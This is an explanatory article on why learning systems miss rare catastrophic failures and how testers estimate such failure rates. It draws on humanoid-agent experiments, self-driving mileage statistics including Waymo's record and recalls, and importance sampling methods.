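# Learning to avoid rare catastrophes when training data contain almost none

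## Rare catastrophes and why a learner misses them

In machine learning, a rare catastrophe is a severe failure so infrequent that a system's training and testing may contain few or no examples of it. The best-known cases involve self-driving cars, but the problem also appears in simple simulations. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained software agents to keep a simulated human body upright. After about 275,000 practice runs, the median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester who watched that agent for 10,000 runs would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no falls.

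The agents had fallen often early in training, but they were much clumsier then. The finished agents, which somebody might use, had almost no falls of their own to learn from.

### Basic terms

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they act, collect rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An episode is one complete run, such as one delivery trip or one attempt to stay standing, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The humanoid's reward was proportional to the height of its head, and the episode ended with a large penalty if its head dropped below 0.7 metres.

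A failure is an episode that ends in the catastrophe under study, and testers record whether or not each episode is a failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use a broader definition in their survey of safety validation, counting any violation of a system's specification as a failure. Work on catastrophes needs the narrower definition because the broader one also includes minor violations, such as delivering a parcel late.

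The failure probability, p, is the chance that an episode under normal operating conditions ends in failure. "Normal operating conditions" has an exact meaning here: the nominal distribution, which gives how often each situation occurs in normal operation. For the humanoid, a situation was the standing pose in which an episode began, and the researchers built a pool of about sixty million such poses to draw from. In their notation,

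p = E[c(X, Z)].

X is the starting situation, drawn from the nominal distribution. Z is all the other randomness in the agent and its surroundings, which the tester can neither see nor control. The function c equals 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. E is the average over X and Z, so the average of c is the share of episodes that fail.

### The ice example

A delivery robot encounters ice on 1 trip in 10,000. Driving fast earns 10 per trip, but on ice the robot crashes half the time. Driving slowly earns 9 and never leads to a crash. In the notation above, X is whether the road is icy and Z is whether the wheels lose their grip. For fast driving, p is 1/10,000 times 1/2, or one crash in 20,000 trips.

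Which speed is better depends on what a crash costs. The average return of fast driving is 10 minus p times that cost:

| Cost of a crash | Average return, fast | Average return, slow | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 9 | fast |
| 20,000 | 9 | 9 | neither |
| 100,000 | 5 | 9 | slow |

### The data problem and the objective problem

Suppose a crash subtracts 100,000 from the return. Slow driving then has the higher average return, 9 against 5, but a learner that maximises its average return will probably miss this if it tries driving fast only 1,000 times. The chance that none of those trips ends in a crash is 0.99995 to the power of 1,000, or about 95 percent. If none does, the learner records an average return of exactly 10 and settles on driving fast. In most of the remaining cases there is a single crash, and the average is −90. No set of 1,000 trips can produce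 an average near the true value of 5.

The data problem is that the learner's objective ranks the two speeds correctly, but its data do not contain the event that determines the ranking. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026) compares this to learning the payoffs of the Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. The sample will probably include no grand prize, whose odds are about 1 in 292 million, though the grand prize is arguably the most important fact about the lottery. Testers face the same problem. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), an article from the Norwegian certification company DNV, warns that ordinary testing can spend most of its budget on uneventful cases, so finding no failures in the sample can be misleading.

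Now suppose a crash reduces the return by 10,000. Fast driving then averages 9.5, and even a learner given the exact value of p will drive fast and crash once in 20,000 trips. That choice maximizes the average return, but the average gives the crash too little weight for anyone who finds that crash rate unacceptable. The learner will drive slowly only if its objective gives bad outcomes extra weight. One way to add that weight is to train on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of episodes.

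Solving one problem does not solve the other. If a crash carries a penalty of 10,000, a billion more trips would make the learner's estimate of 9.5 more precise, but the robot would still drive fast. A very cautious learner, one that judges each speed by its worst 1 percent of trips, would also drive fast if it had only the 1,000 crash-free trips, because the ten worst fast trips all returned 10, which beats 9. Raising the penalty for a crash also fails when the data contain no crashes to penalize. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe a version of this in agents that learn from a store of recent experience, where a large penalty stops working once the catastrophes have dropped out of the store.

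The two problems can also occur together. A robot with a crash penalty of 10,000 that has made only 1,000 trips has both, and it will still drive fast if only one of them is fixed.

### Where rare failures end and other problems begin

Several better-known problems in machine learning resemble this one, most closely class imbalance. A program that learns to recognise vehicles from 990 pictures of cars and 10 of bicycles will tend to recognise bicycles poorly, and engineers can correct for this by, for example, giving each bicycle picture more weight in training. Liu and Feng (2024) say in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that such corrections usually work for ratios below about a thousand to one, but that the ratios in safety-critical perception for driving often exceed a million to one.

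The number of rare cases matters as well as the ratio. A fleet's records might cover ten million fast trips, with about 500 crashes among them. That is one crash in 20,000 trips, well past the range that Liu and Feng give, but 500 crashes may be enough to train a program that predicts crashes. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) supports this for logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, by proving that when events are rare, the fitted model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of rare cases, not of the total number of cases. The fleet therefore has severe class imbalance, while the robot with 1,000 crash-free trips has a different problem, because its records contain no crash to count more heavily. A robot's policy also affects the data it learns from. A picture classifier's pictures stay the same while it learns, but a robot that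 changes how it drives changes which crashes enter its records.

Fat-tailed losses raise a different difficulty, which concerns the size of the harm. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on risk, tests for them by dividing the average of all losses above a threshold by the threshold itself, as the threshold rises without limit. For thin-tailed losses the ratio approaches 1, meaning that losses above a very high threshold exceed it by only a small fraction on average. For fat-tailed losses the ratio stays above 1, and disasters have no typical size. For a power law with an exponent of 1.15, Taleb's illustrative value, the ratio is about 7.7, so losses above a million average 7.7 million.

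The robot's crash is rare, but its cost is a fixed number, so it has no tail of this kind. The hard case is a crash that usually wrecks only the robot but now and then sets fire to a building. That failure is both rare and heavy-tailed. A yes-or-no record preserves how often it happens and discards how bad it was, and even a perfect estimate of p would leave the average return unknown, because a handful of the largest fires could decide it. Taleb compares such records to health insurance that pays everyone who is "very ill" the same lump sum. (Uesato and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" more loosely, for losses that are enormous but have a known maximum.)

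Some failures come from situations that the nominal distribution does not include. Researchers call this distribution shift, and they call the unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution. Koopman distinguishes a frozen road, which is absent because nobody collected data in freezing weather, from a slippery patch on a dry day, which belongs to the conditions the data are meant to represent but is too rare to have appeared. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the data alone. The delivery robot has about a 90% chance of meeting no ice in 1,000 trips, and ice will then be as unfamiliar to it as a flood. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs has the same problem. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) describes detectors that tend to reject rare but legitimate classes as out-of-distribution. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution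 Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, address the same difficulty and report better detection.

The distinction still matters because more trips on the same streets will eventually include ice, at a measurable rate, but will never include conditions that do not occur there. The value of p also does not carry over to a new place. If the operator moves the robot to a town where there is ice on 1 trip in 100, driving fast will cause crashes a hundred times as often.

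A failure that is rare in ordinary use can become common when an opponent tries to cause it. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but it misjudges groups of stones that loop round and connect to themselves. Such groups are "normally very rare". Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that sets them up consistently. It beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, although the same opponent loses to human amateurs.

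Whether this counts as a rare failure depends on who picks the situation. The flaw hardly matters against ordinary players, because p is tiny, but an opponent who can steer the game towards a loop can exploit it however rare loops are in ordinary play. The same distinction affects how well repairs work. After KataGo's developer added looped positions to its training, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained the attacker a little further, it won 92 percent of games with a slight variant of the same trick. A robot on ordinary roads has no opponent searching for the variants an engineer overlooked, so fixing the most common ones can lower p a great deal, even if a determined opponent could still find the rest.

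### Why a safer system has less to learn from

Liu and Feng point out that safer driving produces fewer safety-critical events, which makes it harder for a model to learn from them and improve further. They call the general difficulty of learning from rare events the curse of rarity. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, rarity makes the training signal far noisier.

For example, the delivery robot crashes about five times in 100,000 fast trips. Suppose it learns to brake more gently and now crashes on ice 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 2. Then p falls tenfold, to 5 in a million, and the next 100,000 trips will most likely contain no crash. This is safer for people nearby, but the robot now needs about a million trips to collect another five crashes.

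Something like this happened to the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the agent, saved at regular intervals during training. The failure rate went up and down instead of falling steadily, so the last version was not a particularly safe choice. They attribute this to how rarely the agent saw failures late in training. Random testing did little to help choose among the versions, since 36 of the 50 never failed in it.

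Commercial driving software has moved in the same direction. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that commercial planners, which decide where the car goes next, fail dramatically less often than the standard driver models researchers usually test their methods on. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, still describes collisions and near misses as extremely rare in driving records, so common benchmarks often under-sample the main risks. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still lists the "curse of rarity" among the major obstacles to fully autonomous driving.

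A larger fleet offsets some of this, because more trips produce more rare events even when each trip is safer. But a company that relies on its fleet for such data has to let these events happen on public roads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo's driverless cars keep encountering new situations as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond.

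How much a fleet can learn this way depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, so it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. The other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Testing reveals about 1 percent of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

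Liu and Feng argue that the problem lies in rarity, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. That seems right about why learning is hard. It is less convincing about repair, because Koopman's two cars start with the same overall rate of surprises and differ only in how those surprises are divided among different kinds.

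## Failure probability and how many trials it takes to measure

Koopman's example starts from a known rate of dangerous surprises, but for a real system someone has to measure that rate. Two short calculations show how many trials this takes, one for a test record with no failures and one for a record with some.

### A record without failures

Suppose the delivery robot completes n trips without a crash. If the trips are independent and each ends in a crash with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less plausible the record becomes, so a tester can look for the value of p at which its chance falls to 5 percent:

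(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 3/n after n episodes without a failure. If p were higher than that, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would have no failures. The probability that this robot's p lies below the bound is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

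The robot's 1,000 fast trips without a crash therefore show only that p is below 3 in 1,000, which is sixty times the true value of 1 in 20,000. Showing that p is below 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 crash-free trips, and a robot that crashes exactly that often has only a 5 percent chance of completing them all without a crash. To have an 80 percent chance, its crash rate must be about 13 times lower.

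By the same arithmetic, a tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/p episodes, where p is the probability of failure per episode. For the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 runs, Uesato and colleagues estimated this at more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the agent's entire training used.

### Estimating p itself

Plain Monte Carlo estimates p by running n episodes from the nominal distribution and taking the share that fail. Each episode contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent episodes has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is the square root of that. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

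√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of failures, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent takes about 100 failures. For fast driving on the icy route, observing that many takes about 2 million trips. Halving the error takes four times as many trips.

After 1,000 trips the standard error is about 0.0002, more than four times p. If a crash reduces the return by 100,000, an error of that size shifts the estimated return by about 22, which is much larger than the difference between the two returns being compared, 5 and 9.

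The humanoid experiments match the formula well. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million episodes to measure failure rates to within 20 percent (two standard errors). At one fall in 110,000, that many episodes would produce about 180 falls, for which the formula gives an error of about 15 percent. About 510,000 episodes were enough for a 95 percent chance of estimating the rate to within a factor of three.

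They also ran 160,000 episodes on each of the 50 saved versions of the humanoid, which took 231 days of processor time in total. Two versions never fell, so the researchers assigned them a failure rate of 1 in 160,000. That is more cautious than assigning zero, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 53,000.

### The RAND mileages

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They took the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated how far the cars would have to travel to support three claims. They did the same for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles).

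| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20 percent of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, when it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

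The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, with each mile counted as an episode, and applies if nobody dies. The figure of 8.8 billion applies if the cars kill people as often as human drivers do, in which case testers would expect about 96 deaths. The figure of 11 billion applies if the cars are 20 percent safer and testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would expect about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers over the same distance. An even chance of detecting the difference requires only 5 billion miles. If the cars are only 5 percent safer, the 11 billion miles increase to 215 billion.

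A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because they are based on a human death rate that is known exactly and doesn't change. The actual rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car-industry models used the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This barely affects RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles, because the approximation is accurate enough for a count near 100. The error is large if the cars are much safer than people. For cars with 80 percent fewer deaths, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a test with no deaths needs 275 million.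 An exact calculation gives about 580 million. That is still only a twentieth of 11 billion, so much of RAND's estimate comes from assuming a small improvement.

### What the road data show

Waymo's fleet has since driven close to the smallest of RAND's mileages for deaths. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about 3 where 58 were expected.

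A percentage based on only 3 crashes is uncertain, and Waymo publishes confidence intervals based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The exact method finds the range of true averages compatible with a count of 3. If the long-run average were 8.8 crashes per 271.3 million miles, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing 3 or fewer, and if it were 0.62, there would be the same chance of seeing 3 or more. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent from the benchmark of 58. (The bell curve is unsuitable here because its range, −0.4 to 6.4 crashes, includes negative counts.) Waymo (2026) reported a 92 percent reduction at 170 million miles, and the rise to 95 percent since then could easily be due to chance.

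Individual cities show the limits of the data better. Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and the page lists both cities as a 100 percent reduction. Over the same distances, human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes in Los Angeles and about 2 in Atlanta. The zero in Los Angeles is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes. But by the rule of three, a zero count is compatible with an average of up to 3, so in Atlanta they could be no safer than human drivers in this respect.

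The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. Waymo takes human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by its share of Waymo's driving. The weighting matters because the human rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. The benchmark also changes depending on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles in a crash, so the higher figure is the fair comparison.

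The human benchmark for injury crashes accounts for the 32 percent that nobody reports to the police, but the benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but it would require knowing how many miles they drive. Drivers of newer cars are easier to identify. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 percent below those of all drivers and 90 percent below those of drivers of newer cars.

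The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The 68 percent figure is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone leaves a range of about 59 to 75 percent.

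The IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 public-road crashes involving automated cars from several companies, they judged that only 22 percent qualified. A different standard would change the result, but only a much looser one could remove a gap this large. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage. Other operators publish no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

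### Fatal crashes alone

Waymo says it publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that category could have been fatal.

At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that Waymo's cars are no more deadly than average, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so that death need not be the Waymo car's fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

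A large difference in death rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers could be shown much sooner than a small one. Quartz (2026) gave Waymo's total as just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million per quarter. If Waymo's death rate is 80 percent lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would reach the 580 million miles needed to show the difference in about a year and a half. If it is 20 percent lower, the fleet would need 11 billion miles, which would take more than fifty years at that pace. Both estimates are rough because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads, and most of Waymo's miles were driven elsewhere.

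The other evidence is indirect. The reductions grow with severity, from 68 percent for police-reportable crashes to 82 percent for injuries and 95 percent for serious injuries, and it would be surprising if deaths did not follow the same pattern. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these reconstructions cannot show how often the software would cause crashes that human drivers would not.

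In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list criticises the RAND approach for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Carmakers take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it is driven, so the useful quantity is how much confidence the driving adds.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a car is ten times safer than human drivers and a 10 percent chance that it is twice as dangerous. The safer car would have about a 90 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and the more dangerous one about 11 percent. After such a record, the regulator's confidence that the car is the safer kind should rise from 90 to nearly 99 percent. A regulator who began at 50 percent would reach only 89 percent. So 100 million miles without a death can justify high confidence, but only for someone who already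 had good reasons to be confident. The same contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

### Whether one number is enough

All these calculations assume that the system's failure probability stays constant while the tester measures it, but Waymo's software changes. The company pools miles from all its software and hardware versions, and argues that safety researchers commonly do this and that smaller groups would give less certain results. This is a fair defence of using the pooled figure to describe the fleet's record, but the figure reveals little about the latest release. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about one every five months at the 2026 pace of driving. A release that doubled the rate would add about one more in the same period, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Injury crashes of any severity happen more than thirty times per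 quarter, so they would reveal a doubling much sooner, provided that serious crashes rise along with them.

Places differ as well. IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The failure probability is really a weighted sum,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each w is the share of trips in one kind of situation and each p with a subscript is the failure probability there. A company that expands into new cities changes the weights. It can recalculate p if it knows the separate probabilities, but each of them needs its own failures to estimate, so the total cost is much higher than for the average.

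Counts of rare events follow the Poisson distribution closely even when some miles are far more dangerous than others, as long as one crash does not make another more likely. Shared causes are a bigger problem. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a flooded district or a bad update can cause several crashes together. If crashes come in groups of four, 100 of them give only as much information about the crash rate as 25 independent ones, so the relative error is 20 percent instead of 10.

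A low average failure rate also doesn't prove that the car can handle ordinary situations. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult test and then fail an easier version of it. The average is still valid for such a system, because calculating it requires no assumption about which trips go wrong. But it gives no assurance about any particular manoeuvre, especially one that random driving seldom includes. For example, the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total.

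The average can therefore conceal a situation that the system handles badly every time. Suppose the delivery robot meets a school bus on 1 trip in 100,000 and always hits it. This raises p from 5 to 6 in 100,000. After 2 million trips, the increase would be only about twice the standard error, although twenty trips past a school bus would be enough to make the fault obvious.

In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Waymo issued a recall, a software update that covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after 17 November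 2025, the date by which Waymo said the whole fleet had the new software.

Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the school bus violations didn't affect its crash rates. In the same two cities, its safety page shows 87 and 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A car may be much safer than a human driver per mile and still be dangerous to children getting off a bus. To measure that danger, a tester would have to count violations per stopped bus and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

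Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so a crash in one of those zones would not have changed it.

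## Importance sampling

A tester who controls the situations, in a simulator or on a test track, can learn much faster by making dangerous ones common. For example, twenty trips past a school bus can expose a fault that barely shows in two million ordinary trips. These tests produce failures far more often than normal operation would, and importance sampling corrects for this to estimate the failure probability under normal conditions.

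### The estimator

The tester replaces the nominal distribution, P, with a proposal distribution, Q, which gives how often each situation occurs in the test. Each sampled situation x has an importance weight,

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

A situation that the test makes a thousand times more common than normal has a weight of 1/1,000. The tester runs n episodes, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by n:

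p̂ = (1/n) × [w(X₁)c(X₁, Z₁) + … + w(Xₙ)c(Xₙ, Zₙ)].

This estimate is unbiased, which means that if the tester repeated the whole test many times, the estimates would average out to p. To see why, let f(x) be the chance that an episode fails when it begins in situation x. The test draws x with probability Q(x), and such an episode then adds w(x)f(x) on average. The average over all situations is

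Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x)f(x) = p.

Q cancels, so the tester can choose any proposal for which Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x)f(x) is. This means the test must have some chance of drawing every situation that can occur and can end in failure.

The tester also has to know P. If the real route has ice on 2 trips in 10,000 and the tester assumes 1, every icy trip gets half the weight it should, and the estimate is half what it should be. Running more simulated trips won't reveal the mistake. Importance sampling can supply the crashes that ordinary data lack, but only in situations that have been built into the test and whose frequencies have been measured.

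### The ice example again

Suppose the tester of the delivery robot draws ice on half of all trips. Each icy trip then has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 2 in 10,000. The robot crashes on half of its icy trips, which is a quarter of all trips, so 300 trips produce about 75 crashes. The estimate is

75/300 × 2/10,000 = 1/20,000,

which is the true value of p.

Every crash has the same weight, so the relative error is the same as for a plain Monte Carlo estimate of a 1-in-4 chance: √(0.75/(300 × 0.25)), or 10 percent. On the real route, plain Monte Carlo needs about 2 million trips to be as accurate.

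### The best proposal

If the situation settles the outcome, f(x) is always 0 or 1. The best proposal then draws only situations that fail, in the proportions in which they occur normally:

Q(x) = P(x)f(x)/p.

Every weight equals p, so a single episode gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because it requires knowing p and every situation that leads to failure. But it shows that a test should aim to produce failures that resemble those of normal operation.

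Usually some hidden randomness remains, such as whether the robot's wheels lose their grip. Sampling ice on every trip cuts the number of trips needed from 300 to 100, but no proposal distribution can cut it further, because the robot still crashes on only half of its icy trips.

The best proposal also changes. The variance of the estimate is (S − p²)/n, where

S = Σ P(x)²f(x)/Q(x).

Only S depends on the proposal Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S is at least (Σ P(x)√f(x))², and it reaches that minimum when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The best proposal therefore weights each situation's nominal probability by the square root of its failure chance, as Uesato and colleagues prove.

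For example, suppose wet leaves are as common as ice but cause a crash only 1 time in 50. Ice is 25 times as dangerous, so a tester might draw it 25 times as often as leaves. Reducing the error to 10 percent would then take about 285 trips. Drawing ice only five times as often, using the square root of 25, would take about 166. The first proposal draws leaves so seldom that each crash on them has a very large weight, and the estimate varies widely with the number of such crashes.

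For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues estimated f with a failure predictor trained on earlier, clumsier versions of the agent. They drew standing poses from the nominal distribution, kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure chance, and ran the agent only from the poses they kept. Checking a pose takes very little computation compared with running the agent. They needed 15,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, while plain Monte Carlo needed 510,000. In a simulated driving task, the same accuracy took 750 episodes instead of 11,000.

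### Finding a proposal in stages

A good proposal distribution produces episodes that resemble the failures, but a tester who has seen no failures has no examples to model it on. The cross-entropy method avoids this problem by using a graded score that measures how close each episode came to failing.

Suppose a side wind tips the robot over whenever the strongest gust of the trip is more than 4 standard deviations above average. If the strongest gust per trip follows a bell curve, this happens on about 1 trip in 31,600. A tester who simulates 1,000 trips will probably see no failure. But gust strength is a graded score, so the tester can still pick out the 100 trips with the strongest gusts. These gusts are all more than about 1.28 standard deviations above average, with a mean of 1.75. The tester then moves the centre of the bell curve to 1.75 and simulates another 1,000 trips.

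The strongest tenth of gusts now exceed about 3.04. The tester weights these trips by P/Q, so that they count as they would in normal operation, and their weighted average is 3.32. With the curve centred there, about a quarter of the next 1,000 trips end in failure. The weighted average gust in those failures is 4.23, and the tester centres the final proposal there. A last batch of 1,000 trips estimates p to within about 7 percent. The procedure takes 4,000 trips, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 7 million for the same precision.

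The cross-entropy method is named after the quantity it minimises when updating the proposal. At each stage, it picks from a chosen family the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current target. This divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, point out that the basic method wastes most of its samples because it learns only from the top group at each stage. An improved version uses all of them by replacing the yes-or-no failure record with a smooth curve that gives partial credit to near-failures. It sharpens the curve at each stage until only real failures count.

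Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, uses a graded score without needing a proposal or weights. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the wind example, 1 trip in 10 has a gust above 1.28. Of those, 1 in 10 has a gust above 2.33, and further levels at 3.09 and 3.72 each cut the number by ten again. About 32 percent of the trips above 3.72 are also above 4. Multiplying these shares gives

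0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.000032,

or about 1 in 31,000.

The tester gets enough trips above each level by copying the trips that have already passed it, varying the copies slightly, and discarding any that fall back below. For an episode that unfolds over time, the tester can copy the simulation when it crosses a level and let each copy continue with new random draws. The copies resemble one another, so 1,000 of them give less information than 1,000 independent trips.

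Both methods cannot make progress when the only signal is whether the episode failed. If none of the first 1,000 trips fails, they all have the same score, so there is no highest-scoring tenth to learn from and no intermediate level to set. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for not comparing their method with either. They estimated that the cross-entropy method would need far more than 300,000 humanoid episodes to fit a useful proposal. They could have used the humanoid's lowest head height as a graded score, but it is unclear whether an agent that sways a little is any closer to falling.

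A poor score can also lead the search away from the danger. If the tester scores the delivery robot by how close it comes to other objects, the method will probably favour narrow pavements over ice, because a robot on an empty icy street has a perfect safety score until its wheels slip.

### When the proposal misses a way to fail

Suppose low sun blinds the robot's camera on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot crashes on half of those trips. Glare then causes as many crashes as ice, and the true value of p doubles to 1 in 10,000. The tester has not thought about glare, and the simulator draws it only once in a million trips.

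| Situation | Normal frequency | Frequency in the test | Weight | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| Glare | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Neither | nearly always | about 1 in 2 | about 2 | 0 |

The test meets the condition for an unbiased estimate because glare has some chance of appearing, but 300 trips have only a 0.03 percent chance of including it. The tester will almost certainly see about 75 crashes on ice, estimate p at 1 in 20,000 and calculate an error of 10 percent. That estimate is half the true value of p, but the tester can't detect this from the results.

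The estimate is still right on average because a few tests give estimates that are far too high. About 3 tests in 20,000 include a crash in glare, and the crash's weight of 100 raises the estimate to 1 in 3, more than 3,000 times too high. The tester would need about 50 million trips with this proposal to get the error down to 10 percent, compared with 1 million for plain Monte Carlo.

Testers often check the weights by calculating an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. For a failure probability, the weights that matter are those of the failed episodes:

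(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the ice test, 75 crashes with equal weights give an effective number of 75. If one crash had as much weight as the other 74 together, the effective number would fall to about 4, and the tester would know not to trust the estimate. But this check uses only the failures that have occurred, so it still gives 75 in the test that misses glare.

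Gao and Karniadakis show the same thing in a standard kind of test problem, where two random inputs can lead to failure in three separate regions. They ran each method 50 times. On the hardest version, the improved cross-entropy method was off by 24 percent on average, but its results varied by only 7 percent between runs. It kept missing the third region, so repeating the test would have made a wrong answer look reliable. A more flexible proposal, with six components instead of three, increased the error to 31 percent.

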